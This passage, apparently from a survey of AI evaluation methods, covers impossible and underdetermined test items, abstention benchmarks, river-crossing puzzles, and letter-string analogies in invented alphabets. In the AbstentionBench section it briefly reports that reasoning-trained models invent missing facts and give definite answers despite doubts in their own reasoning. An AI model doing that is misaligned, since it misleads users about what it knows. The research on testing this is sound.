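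Limited attention also explains part of what happens in people. Kucwaj and colleagues found that general reasoning ability accounted for most of the differences in how well adults resisted distractors. Young children often look mainly at the third picture in a verbal analogy and neglect the first two. In *Children’s Failure in Analogical Reasoning Tasks*, Glady, French and Thibaut (2017) showed children the first pair alone before revealing the rest of the question. The children did better this way, even though the tempting wrong option was still there. At least some of them could use the relation, and had been choosing the associate because they had not looked at the pair that defined it.

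## Impossible items: questions with no correct answer and data with no rule

An impossible item has no correct answer, or none that anyone could infer from the data, whereas a distractor leaves the correct answer unchanged. Impossible items therefore show what a model does when it has no correct answer to find. The courier who delivers parcels under 5 kg for free can illustrate the main kinds.

| Kind | Example | What it checks |
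|---|---|---|
| Contradictory item | A parcel weighs less than 4 kg and more than 6 kg. Is delivery free? | Whether the model checks the conditions or answers any question of a familiar form |
| Underdetermined item | A red parcel is going to Leeds. Is delivery free? | Whether the answer depends on the fact that the rule needs |
| Ruleless data | A list of parcels for which a coin toss decided who paid | How well a model can score on new cases through chance, memory or leaked answers |

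A model that applies the weight rule should object that no parcel can weigh both less than 4 kg and more than 6 kg, and should ask what the red parcel weighs. A model that copies the answers to similar questions would probably answer both questions anyway. With the coin-toss list, any model can memorise the parcels it has seen, but none should beat chance on new ones.

### Proving that the conditions conflict

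Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, had 15 language models write short texts under up to 12 conditions at a time, such as a banned letter or a fixed number of sentences. A program checked each condition. Another 444 prompts were impossible on purpose, and Vasileva required a proof of the conflict for each. A text cannot avoid the letter "e" and also include "telephone". The first letters of three sentences cannot spell a five-letter word. If every sentence must begin with the last word of the one before, some word has to occur twice, which breaks a ban on repeating words. (That last proof only works if the text has at least two sentences, so the instructions must also exclude a one-sentence answer.)

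Proofs are necessary because test builders can easily create conflicts by accident. When Vasileva's program drew 12 of its 36 types of condition at random, it rejected about 98 per cent of the combinations as incompatible. An earlier version of the benchmark had a different fault. An audit found that 106 of 189 logic puzzles had more than one valid solution, but the scoring program accepted only one. Vasileva also left out conflicts that existed only in the scoring program, because a model cannot reason about a program it never sees.

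No model met all the conditions of an impossible prompt, which shows only that the scoring program is consistent with the proofs that the prompts are impossible. When a required word contained a banned letter, the models included the word 73 to 100 per cent of the time and avoided the letter at most 7 per cent of the time. This pattern held when the prompt contained two to six further conditions. When the instructions both required and banned digits, the models usually left digits out.

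A model would produce this result if it wrote as usual without detecting the conflict, because ordinary prose is full of e's, or if it detected the conflict and broke the rule only where it had to. Counting the other e's would distinguish the two cases, since a model in the second case would avoid e's in the rest of the text. Vasileva does not report how often models pointed out a conflict, and the scoring gave no credit for doing so. The results therefore show which instruction models break, but not whether they detected the conflict.

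### Six pairs in a three-seat boat

In a classic puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals may never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. *LLM+AL* (2025) uses 16 variants that John McCarthy published in 1998, some of them deliberately unsolvable. Four of each cannot cross in the two-seat boat. With a three-seat boat, five of each can cross but six cannot. The unsolvable variants are also near-miss items, because changing one number in a solvable puzzle changes the correct answer to "impossible".

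The proof for four of each works by listing positions. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) counts 26 permitted positions for a two-seat boat. The starting position is one of 11 that lead only to one another, and the goal is not among them. The paper also proves that three seats are too few for six or more of each.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) included puzzles beyond this limit in *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. They gave the models puzzles of increasing size and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point. In their river crossing puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat had two seats for two or three actor-agent pairs and three seats for more.

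This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs. An actor can be with an agent only if the actor's own agent is also there, so actors never outnumber agents where any agent is present. Any solution would therefore also solve the missionaries and cannibals puzzle with the same number of pairs, which is impossible. The study still scored every attempt at these sizes as a failure.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written mostly by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out the mistake and argued that the models had scored zero for correctly recognising an impossible puzzle. That may be true of some answers, but Lawsen quotes none from the river crossing, and a model that proposed an illegal crossing would also have scored zero.

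Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs. They maintain that most models already failed with three pairs, where a solution takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about four correct moves on the three-pair puzzle, but about 100 in the Tower of Hanoi, which involves moving a stack of disks between pegs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large river crossings are rarer on the web, so the model may have seen few examples. If so, the model depends on familiar cases. But the puzzles also differ in how they are solved, because a simple routine gives every move in the Tower of Hanoi, whereas a river crossing requires a search.

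Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the river-crossing puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model had little trouble with two or three pairs in a two-seat boat, so the early failures were not common to all reasoning models of the time. It also got 100 pairs across in a four-seat boat. That takes 197 crossings but no search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model did worst with four and five pairs in a three-seat boat, where few sequences of crossings work.

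A deliberate test could use two puzzles, one with five pairs and one with six, each with a three-seat boat. The puzzles look almost the same, but only the one with five pairs can be solved. A model that calls both impossible may be giving up, while one that offers a crossing for both has not checked its moves. To tell these failures apart, researchers would have to record claims of impossibility separately from illegal crossings.

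### When a fact is missing

An underdetermined item can look just like a question the model has answered many times. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, many of which lacked a necessary fact. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, and the owner asks how much to give the dog but doesn't mention its weight. The model should abstain, and asking for the weight or explaining why it matters counts as abstaining.

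Kirichenko and colleagues made unanswerable mathematics and science questions by taking existing ones and deleting everything before the final question. They kept the originals as answerable counterparts. In the kiwi problem, this would leave only "How many kiwis does Oliver have?", which is obviously missing information. Deleting only the number for Friday would leave a question that looks much more like a familiar one, making it a harder test for a model that relies on resemblance. A model that still answers 190 after all the numbers are deleted has almost certainly memorized the problem.

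The models' abstention rates ranged from nearly perfect on some sets of questions to nearly zero on others, and larger Llama models did little better than smaller ones. Two models with additional training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than comparable models without it. They often invented the missing facts, and gave definite answers even when they had expressed doubt in their written reasoning. Letting them reason for longer made them more accurate on reasoning tasks but generally less likely to abstain.

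A small language model classified responses as abstentions or not. It agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, so small differences between the tested models mean little. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the rates may not hold for current ones.

Some tests use open research problems instead of incomplete questions. *The Impossible Test* (Noever and McKee, 2024) collects 675 of them and counts only "I don't know" or a similar reply as correct. The best models then available gave such a reply to about 69 per cent of the problems. But an open problem may well have an answer that follows from known facts. One item asks for confirmation that a prime number always lies between two consecutive squares. A proof would make the scoring key for that item wrong, but a question that asks for a dog's dose without giving its weight will stay unanswerable whatever is discovered.

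### Failing to notice, or trained to answer

A model that answers an impossible question may have missed the problem, or it may have noticed and answered anyway because its training rewarded answers. People do this too. In a French study from around 1980, teachers told young pupils how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age. Most of the children combined the numbers to get an age. They surely knew that the number of animals does not determine the captain's age, but they had learned that school problems have answers.

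Kirichenko and colleagues found evidence of a similar effect when they compared versions of one open model saved at successive stages of training. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can verify, made the model abstain less. If every question in such training has an answer, declining to answer never earns a reward. This seems a likelier cause than practice in mathematics making the model worse at detecting gaps in a question. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution, but their answers do not state this. A definite answer is therefore weak evidence that a model failed to detect that a problem was unsolvable.

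Refusals are just as ambiguous. A model trained to be cautious may decline any question that looks odd, and so score well on impossible items without checking anything. The remedy is to test it on answerable versions of the same questions too. Suppose a model declines 70 of 100 incomplete questions. If it also declines 65 of the 100 complete versions, the missing fact has made almost no difference, but if it declines only 5, it is responding to the missing fact. Kirichenko and colleagues report that when their models abstained, they were usually right to, so excessive caution was not the main problem there.

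Researchers can also tell the model that some questions may have no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction increased abstention, but they doubt that it addresses the underlying weakness. If such an instruction makes a model decline incomplete questions but still answer complete ones, the model could already detect the missing information and lacked only an instruction that allowed it to abstain.

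### Answers with no rule behind them

Gray's automaton data provably determined the missing answers. A control dataset with no rule is guaranteed not to determine them, so any success on new cases must have another source. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) describes software that pairs every rule with such a control. The software fine-tunes small language models on 57 of the 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9 and tests them on the other 24.

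Under one rule, the answer is always the sum plus 18, so 2 + 3 gives 23. In the control, each sum has its own random offset between 1 and 18, so 2 + 3 might give 9 and 2 + 4 might give 21. A model can memorise either set, so a good fit to the training sums doesn't show whether it found a rule. In a sample run that the manual includes to illustrate its output, the training error of a model with 410 million parameters fell almost to zero on both sets.

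On average, no learner can match more than one in 18 of the random offsets, or about 1.3 correct answers on the 24 new sums. If a model trained on the control scores far above that, the test answers have probably leaked into its training data, or the scoring is faulty.

Marques and colleagues compare the rule and its control with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability that chance alone would produce a difference this large. If the control model gets 1 of the 24 new sums right, a score of 6 under the rule is significant at the 5 per cent level. A model with that score still gets three-quarters of the new sums wrong, so a significant difference is not enough to show that it learned the rule.

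The control answers also have a different distribution from the rule's. They run from 3 to 36, while the rule's run from 20 to 36 and cluster around 28. A model that always answered 28 would be right for 9 of the 81 sums under the rule. The toolkit avoids this problem with its other main rule, which adds 18 if the first number is at least as large as the second and 9 otherwise, so 5 + 3 gives 26 and 3 + 5 gives 17. The control for this rule shuffles the rule's answers among the sums, so each answer appears as often in the control as under the rule. This rule is also a better test because a model cannot follow it just by adding a constant to sums it already knows.

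The manual reports no findings about either rule. Even if a model clearly succeeded on the 24 test sums, it could have done so by analogy, because the software picks them at random and most have close neighbours in the training set.

### Impossible languages

Linguists call a language impossible if it breaks the patterns that all human languages share. Such a language need not lack rules, and its rules can be strict. In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models on altered versions of English. In one, the ending of a verb comes four words late, as in "He clean his very messy bookshelf s". The models predicted the altered languages less well than the versions closer to English. This counted against the 2023 claim by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors that such programs cannot distinguish the possible from the impossible.

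*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada, Montero and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems with this evidence. The linguist Tim Hunter objected that the comparison changed two things at once. The version closer to English keeps the ending next to its verb, while the altered version moves it further away and places it by counting words. The distance alone could have made the altered version harder to learn. A fairer control would move the ending just as far, but use a rule based on sentence structure, as human languages do. Other researchers then extended the tests to more languages and found that an impossible version of Italian was easier to predict than real Italian.

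Leivada and colleagues tested whether ungrammatical sentences can be identified by the probability a model gives them. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as one in which John craves a glass of cold water, and changed the endings. "Water cold" is ungrammatical, "cold tears" is grammatical but strange, and "cold laptops" is grammatical but makes no sense. If probability tracked grammar, the models should have given the ungrammatical endings the lowest probability. All eight models gave the nonsensical endings a lower probability than the ungrammatical ones. Seven gave the strange endings about the same probability as the ungrammatical ones, and the eighth gave them a lower one.

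A low probability therefore does not show that a sentence is ungrammatical. The models may still have learned grammatical rules, because a sentence's probability also depends on how likely anyone is to express the thought. The models did give the ungrammatical sentences lower probabilities than the originals.

### Impossible and merely unlikely events

The same kind of measurement is more informative about analogy when resemblance favours the impossible sentence. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) compares sentences about unlikely events with sentences about impossible ones. For example, an explorer could conceivably give a car a parking ticket but a brake could not, even though "brake" is closely associated with "car". A model should prefer "explorer" if it relies on what is possible and "brake" if it relies on association.

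In pairs of this kind, every model tested gave the impossible sentence a higher probability at least half the time, in both English and Mandarin. The models did much better when the impossible word was unrelated to the rest of the sentence, or when the possible event was a typical one. Their success on easier pairs therefore depended partly on association. Common words also tended to get higher probabilities than rare ones. Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge word frequency as a possible confound, but association still had an effect after they controlled for frequency statistically.

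In all the impossible events, an object did something only a living being can do, so the result may not extend to other kinds of impossibility. The models also had not been trained to answer questions, and the test measured only which sentence they assigned a higher probability. A model could assign a high probability to the word "brake" and still answer correctly when asked whether a brake can issue a ticket.

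Within those limits, larger models had no advantage on pairs like "explorer" and "brake". Michaelov and colleagues followed Pythia models of ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. No model scored above chance on these pairs at any stage, and the larger ones, if anything, tended to get worse. On the other English comparisons, accuracy generally rose with training, and the largest models finished highest.

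## Invented languages and altered alphabets for models with unknown training data

Researchers can remove similar cases from a training set only if they control it. Outsiders rarely know what text a large language model has trained on, and even its maker cannot easily list everything in trillions of words that resembles a given question. A correct answer may therefore come from a rule or from a close match in the training data that the tester doesn't know about. Researchers usually address this by inventing the test material, as Jean Berko did with the made-up word "wug".

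One way to test a model whose training data is unknown is to change a condition of a familiar task but keep its procedure. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls this a counterfactual task. A model that uses a general procedure should do about as well under the new condition, while one that relies on habits tied to the old condition should do worse. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did worse, but still beat chance on most tasks. Researchers disagree about what such a drop means, and their most detailed dispute is about letter puzzles.

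### Letter strings in a shuffled alphabet

In what psychologists call a letter-string analogy, people are told that a b c d becomes a b c e and asked what i j k l should become. Most answer i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet. These puzzles are called analogies, although the intended solution follows a rule, as it does in verbal analogies.

Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 university students in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022; journal version 2023). GPT-3 did better overall, without any training on the task. But the ordinary alphabet and remarks about its order are common in written text. Damian Hodel and Jevin West therefore tried larger steps between letters and an invented alphabet in *Response* (2023). People still did well, but GPT-3 did badly on four of the six types of puzzle.

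Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with 28 alphabets made by reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, and others made from non-letter symbols. Every prompt included the alphabet. On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across alphabets, while the accuracy of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell sharply, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, including the ordinary one, people solved 75 per cent, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent.

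People's advantage was smaller on harder puzzles. When the new string differed from the example in one more way, such as having every letter doubled, people solved 36 per cent of the puzzles and GPT-4 solved 27 per cent.

Some puzzles in an altered alphabet are not conflict items, because the ordinary alphabet gives the same answer. In one of Lewis and Mitchell's examples, b and u are swapped, and the solver must change i j k l in the same way that a u c d changes to a u c e. The answer is i j k m in either alphabet. If e and m are swapped instead, a b c d becomes a b c m and the correct answer is i j k e, but a solver who relies on the ordinary alphabet will still answer i j k m. The share of wrong answers that would be right in the ordinary alphabet is therefore better evidence of reliance on it than the fall in accuracy.

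### The counting objection

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet makes the task harder for a reason unrelated to analogy. The solver has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models were known to count badly.

Without code, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024 solved 21.7 per cent of puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet and steps of one or two letters. When it could write and run short programs, it was about as accurate as the 196 people tested (p = 0.92). The version with code scored 22.5 per cent when told not to use it. Reasoning in words before answering helped, but less than code did. Without code, GPT-4 correctly named the distance between two letters only 10.8 per cent of the time, even though the letters were never more than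 two places apart.

In a worked example from the preprint by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), the invented alphabet began x y l k w b f z t, and GPT-4 had to complete k w b f after seeing q a h v become q a h m. GPT-4's program found that the letters of q a h v were at positions 12, 13, 14 and 15, and those of q a h m at 12, 13, 14 and 17. The last letter had moved two places, so GPT-4 moved f two places and gave the correct answer, k w b t.

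"Human level" here is well short of perfect. In the preprint, GPT-4 with code solved 70 of 120 puzzles. But some of the errors were reasonable and are no evidence of answering by resemblance, because a single example often fits more than one rule. For instance, sorting x k l y w by the invented alphabet gives x y l k w, but so does swapping the second and fourth letters. In the published version, 38 per cent of GPT-4's errors with code followed such an alternative rule. The figure for people was 39 per cent in Lewis and Mitchell's *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), an earlier report on their experiments.

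### Is counting the whole explanation?

Lewis and Mitchell had checked whether the models could use the invented alphabets at all by asking which letter came just before or after a given one. The models were usually right. Puzzles with steps of one letter require no harder use of the alphabet, so an inability to find neighbouring letters cannot explain all the errors. However, the models also have to discover the relation in a puzzle, whereas the questions in the check stated it.

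Lewis and Mitchell's other evidence comes from digit matrices, which are grids with a missing entry. For example, if the first row is 2 5 6, the second is 5 6 2 and the third begins 6 2, the missing digit is 5. Webb and colleagues had invented these matrices for their original study to ensure that GPT-3 could not have encountered them in training. Lewis and Mitchell altered the grids in two ways.

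| Solver | Original | Blank in a random position | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 48.0% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 79.2% |

Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference, so the models did not need familiar digits. The symbol version left out puzzles in which digits increase or decrease, because the symbols have no order. Moving the blank cut GPT-4's accuracy by 33 points, although it could say where the blank was in all nine test grids. Counting letters cannot explain this result, but moving the blank may add another difficulty. When the blank is in the last cell, the answer is the next item in the text, which is what a language model is trained to predict. When the blank is elsewhere, the model has to go back and fill a gap.

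Lewis and Mitchell's results show that these models' success depended on the usual form of the puzzles, but not that the models had copied answers. A model could have learned the rule "replace the last letter with the next one" but memorised only the ordinary alphabet.

Webb and colleagues' results show that GPT-4 could find and apply many of the rules once a program handled the positions. The results don't rule out analogy either, because the program turned an unfamiliar string of letters into a familiar kind of number sequence. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that people also solve new problems by recasting them as familiar ones, and that GPT-4 itself wrote the program. Their reply answers the objection that GPT-4 had stored the solutions, but GPT-4 may still have relied on a stored method.

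Both accounts can explain one detail in the preprint. Ten puzzles required the solver to extend a string by a letter two places further on, and GPT-4 got nine wrong even though it could use code. In those nine, it assumed a step of one place instead of using code to measure the step. It may have miscounted, as Webb and colleagues believe, or it may have fallen back on the most common kind of sequence.

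Neither side tested reasoning models. Current models usually reason at length and can often run code, so a score of 21.7 per cent for GPT-4 alone is weak evidence of how they would perform.

### Languages drawn at random

In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) drew whole languages at random, whereas a shuffled alphabet is still a variation on something familiar. Each language is a set of strings of a, b and c, defined by a simple machine with three states. Each letter moves the machine to a state that depends only on that letter and the current state, and the string belongs to the language if the machine ends in an accepting state.

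One such language treats a, b and c as 0, 1 and 2, and accepts a string if its sum is divisible by 3. For the string b c a b, the running sums are 1, 3, 3 and 4. If each letter is followed by 1 when the string so far belongs to the language and by 0 when it does not, the record is b0 c1 a1 b0.

Gupta and colleagues set two tasks. In the prediction task, the model saw a record of 30 letters with the last mark missing and had to supply it. In the completion task, it saw 30 strings from the language and had to complete a new string so that it also belonged to the language.

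They compared the models with n-gram programs, which work purely by resemblance. A 6-gram program takes the last five symbols, looks for the same five earlier in the prompt and repeats what followed them. If it finds no match, it tries a shorter sequence. It is close to a nearest-neighbour learner and has no representation of states. An exhaustive search through all three-state machines showed how well a solver could do if given the type of rule in advance.

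| Solver | Completion | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| 6-gram program | 91.7% | 93.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5, with the structure described | 87.5% | 96.6% |

No language model matched the 6-gram program when the prompt gave no hint of the structure. These lower scores do not mean that the models were answering by resemblance, since the 6-gram program always does so and scored higher. Even a score of 93 per cent would not have shown that a model had found the rule. The 6-gram program and the exhaustive search differ by only three points on the prediction task, so few of its items distinguish following the rule from answering by resemblance.

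The language based on sums contains items that separate them better. The letter *a* never changes the mark, and *b* or *c* after a mark of 1 always gives 0. These two rules settle five-ninths of the items. In the rest, *b* or *c* follows a mark of 0, and the answer depends on whether the earlier sum left a remainder of 1 or 2. The last mark and letter do not show which, so a solver that uses only those will be right about half the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93.5 per cent on the easier items and 43.8 per cent on the others, while the 6-gram program scored 97.3 and 60.7 per cent. Gupta and colleagues read 60 of Claude's explanations and found that they identified local regularities, such as *a* leaving the mark unchanged, but never treated the letters as numbers.

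GPT-5's last row in the table complicates the conclusion that models cannot learn unfamiliar languages. In that version, the prompt described the machine as a house with three rooms whose doors always lead to the same places, and GPT-5 did as well as the exhaustive search on the prediction task. Evidently, it could find the particular rule once the prompt specified the kind of rule, and it scored lower without the description because it did not consider that kind. The results on the completion task are less clear. The house description raised GPT-5's score, but a plain statement that the strings came from a three-state machine gave only 66.0 per cent. GPT-5 was tested on only 30 languages per prompt, so differences of a few points mean little.

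De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, reached a similar result with more varied tasks and older models, the newest from 2024. Four language models had to learn nine tasks, mostly yes-or-no judgements about strings in artificial alphabets. Standard programs such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour learners beat the models' average accuracy on half of the tasks. The models did best with 50 to 100 examples in the prompt, far more than the handful testers usually supply. With that many, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models must have been learning from the examples. Their accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, as it would if they relied on resemblance.

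### Checking that the material is new

Invented material can enter the training data once someone publishes it. Hodel and West's alphabet appeared in August 2023, and the version of GPT-4 that Webb and colleagues tested had training data up to December. They repeated the test with a new alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well as before. Without code, the later version scored about the same as an earlier one whose training data ended before the first alphabet appeared. Memory of the published puzzles is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-4's scores.

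Random sampling avoids a bias towards well-known problems, but it does not guarantee that a problem is new. There are only 78,786 languages of the kind Gupta and colleagues used, and they point out that some may well occur in training data. Machines with more states would produce so many languages that most could not occur there.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described odd rules for invented languages to GPT-4o and to versions of Qwen, OLMo and Llama, without giving any sample answers. They then searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. Only one string turned up, at most four times in any collection, and always in an unrelated context.

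An exact search misses paraphrases, so the researchers also used a program that predicts the next piece of text from the longest matching passage in the same collections. They tried it on 12 versions of their translation prompts. For one version, the piece of text it rated most probable occurred in the correct answer, but in a different place. This check is useful because a model that merely continued familiar passages would behave like the program. Neither check can rule out that the training data contain similar puzzles in different words. Both are also more informative about OLMo, whose training data are public, than about GPT-4o, whose data are secret.

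Zimmerman and colleagues also had to show that the models were using the rules and not just echoing the prompt. In one set of prompts, the first listed letter pairs that are rare in English and told the model to write a story in a language built from them. The second showed the same list but asked for a story in ordinary English, and the third asked for an English story without showing the list.

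| Model | English story, no list | English story, list shown | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The figures are the median share of letter pairs in the story that came from the list, after the researchers removed the text around it. Showing the list without telling models to use it had a small effect, while adding that instruction had a very large one. Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, did not reliably distinguish between the two prompts that contained the list.

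These results are evidence that language models do more than continue familiar sequences of words. But the prompts included the rules, so the models did not have to discover them. GPT-4o might follow a description of an invented language but fail to work out the same language from examples.

### Meaningful and meaningless names

In Hero's Journey, a text game by Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), a warrior must defeat a guardian with the right weapon. The choice of weapon depends on the guardian's class and role, and the model has to infer the rule from accounts of earlier fights. In one version of the rule, the class determines the weapon's size and the role determines its colour. Other versions add exceptions or determine which steps the warrior must take. The accounts always contain enough information to recover the rule.

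Zheng and colleagues used either meaningful names, such as "dragon-blooded", or nonce names, such as "krev_A". A model that relied on what it had read about dragons and rangers should do worse with nonce names. GPT-5.4-mini did equally well with both, and Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better with nonce names on the weapon tasks, so these models did not need the meaning of the names to succeed. But a model can copy a nonce name from an earlier fight as easily as a real word, so this does not show that they had found the rules.

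To look for copying, Zheng and colleagues varied how many relevant accounts the prompt contained. On several tasks, GPT-5.4-mini and the open model GPT-OSS-120B improved until there were enough accounts to determine the rule, then levelled off even when the number of accounts doubled, which fits rule learning. On one task, where the class decides whether the role controls size or colour, their performance peaked while there were still too few accounts to determine the rule, and then fell. A model that picks at random among the weapons it has seen would produce this pattern, because its success rate drops from a third when one of three weapons is correct to a sixth when one of six is.

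The scoring also penalised trial and error. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the model succeeds on attempt *t*, it earns

(*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1)

With nine options, a correct answer on the first attempt scores 1, on the third 0.25 and on the ninth 0. People scored on average 13 percentage points higher than the best model, though only seven people took part. The six models included Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and those already named. They are recent, but none was among the strongest available in late 2026.

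### When added demands hide a known rule

Suppose a solver finds the right rule for a share *r* of letter-string puzzles, and each puzzle then requires *m* look-ups in the alphabet, each correct with probability *p*. If the errors are independent,

accuracy = *r* × *p*^*m*

With *r* = 0.9 and no look-up errors, accuracy is 90 per cent. If an unfamiliar alphabet lowers *p* to 0.8 and a puzzle takes three look-ups, accuracy falls to 46 per cent, although the solver finds the rule just as often.

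To estimate *r*, researchers need to measure *p* separately. Lewis and Mitchell did so by asking for neighbouring letters, and Webb and colleagues by asking for distances. The two groups reached opposite conclusions partly because GPT-4 did much worse on the distance questions. The measure should match the steps a solver takes, which may differ from one puzzle to the next.

Invented strings can also be hard for a language model to read, because the model receives text in chunks called tokens and an invented string may break into tokens it has rarely seen. Gupta and colleagues put commas between the letters in their completion task so that every letter would be a separate token, but this lowered accuracy.

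Hero's Journey also tested whether models could act on the rule. GPT-5.4-mini scored 10 points higher on weapons and 27 points higher on steps when it only had to name them than when it had to play the game. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, since only the game penalised repeated attempts. But Qwen3.5-27B scored 11 points higher on steps when it played, perhaps because it could learn from failed attempts.

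Even if a model really cannot apply a rule to unfamiliar material, it may not be copying when it succeeds on ordinary material. It may have learned the rule but lack the facts needed to apply it, like someone who adds correctly in columns but makes mistakes in base 9. Conversely, a model that succeeds in an invented alphabet may have used the rule only because no familiar answer was available, and may still answer ordinary puzzles from memory.

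A better experiment would vary unfamiliarity and difficulty independently. A step of five letters in the ordinary alphabet requires counting but no new symbols, while deleting a doubled letter in an invented alphabet requires neither counting nor knowledge of the alphabet's order. The first puzzle should be harder for the model if counting is the obstacle, and the second if unfamiliarity is. Hodel and West's data contain something close to both. GPT-3 did badly on most puzzles with larger steps even in the ordinary alphabet, but removed doubled letters about as well in the invented alphabet as in the original puzzles. That favours the counting explanation. However, GPT-3 also did about as well as before at sorting letters into the invented order, which requires using the new alphabet.

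## Comparing a model's answers with those of rule and analogy learners

The dispute over letter strings was partly about what score a solver with the right rule should reach. Researchers can often find out by building such a solver. They give the model's task to one program that follows rules and another that relies on resemblance, then check which program's answers are closer to the model's. Gupta and colleagues compared language models with an exhaustive search and a 6-gram program in this way. If the task is small enough, researchers can work out the answers by hand.

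Suppose a four-letter string is a "yes" if its first and last letters match, and a "no" otherwise. The training set includes BXYB, a "yes". Nine out of ten training strings with a doubled letter in the middle also happen to be "yes". On the test, a rule learner compares the first and last letters. A nearest-neighbour learner judges resemblance by the letter in each position and by whether the middle letters are doubled. A guesser picks "yes" or "no" with equal probability.

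| Kind of item | Example | Rule learner | Nearest-neighbour learner | Guesser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | BXZB (yes) | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Near miss | BXYD (no) | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Distractor | BXXD (no) | 100% | about 10% | 50% |
| Randomly labelled | QKTM (coin toss) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The nearest-neighbour scores assume that BXYB is the closest training string to both BXZB and BXYD, and that the closest one to BXXD has a doubled middle. No single row is enough to identify the type of learner. Scores on the ordinary items distinguish the guesser from the rule and nearest-neighbour learners, and scores on the near misses and distractors distinguish those two from each other. The randomly labelled items are a control, like the random offsets of Marques and colleagues.

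The 10 per cent for distractors is the least certain figure in the table because it depends on the learner's measure of similarity taking doubled letters into account. If it doesn't, the learner treats BXXD like any other string. The near-miss score depends only on the assumption that two strings are similar if they share three of their four letters.

A model that always answers "no" would get every near miss like BXYD right. Half of the near misses should therefore have "yes" as the correct answer, such as CKLC, which differs by one letter from CKLD, a known "no", so that this model scores 50 per cent.

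### What a score of 60 per cent can mean

Real models rarely score 0 or 100. Suppose one gets 60 of 100 near misses right. The usual approximate 95 per cent interval for a proportion *p* measured on *n* items is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40/100) = 0.60 ± 0.096

or about 50 to 70 per cent. That is far from both the rule learner and the nearest-neighbour learner, but only just excludes the guesser. With 400 items, the interval would shrink to about 55 to 65 per cent.

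When the rule and the closest example disagree, a score of 50 per cent could mean that the model is guessing, or that it follows the rule half the time and copies the example the other half. Adding more of these items does not distinguish the two. Ordinary items often do, because a model that guesses gets half of them right, while one that mixes rule and copying gets them all right. But a model might answer ordinary items with confidence and guess only when the rule and the closest example disagree.

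Asking each question several times can separate these cases. Suppose the tester asks each of the 100 near misses ten times, either sampling the model's answers at random or changing the order of the examples in the prompt. A model that guesses will be right about five times out of ten on most strings, and will score nine or more, or one or less, on only about two of the 100. A model that applies the rule to some strings and copies on others will get one of these extreme scores on nearly all of them.

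Repeating a string cannot identify a model that switches between applying the rule and copying the closest example from one attempt to the next, because its answers look like random guesses. To identify such a model, the task needs a third possible answer that neither the rule nor the closest example would give, like the third label in Chan and colleagues' experiment on learning in context.

Repeated answers to the same string don't count as new items. Treating the 1,000 answers as independent would give a margin of error of 3 points, but if the model gives the same answer to a string every time, the margin is still about 10 points.

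### A program that learns many rules

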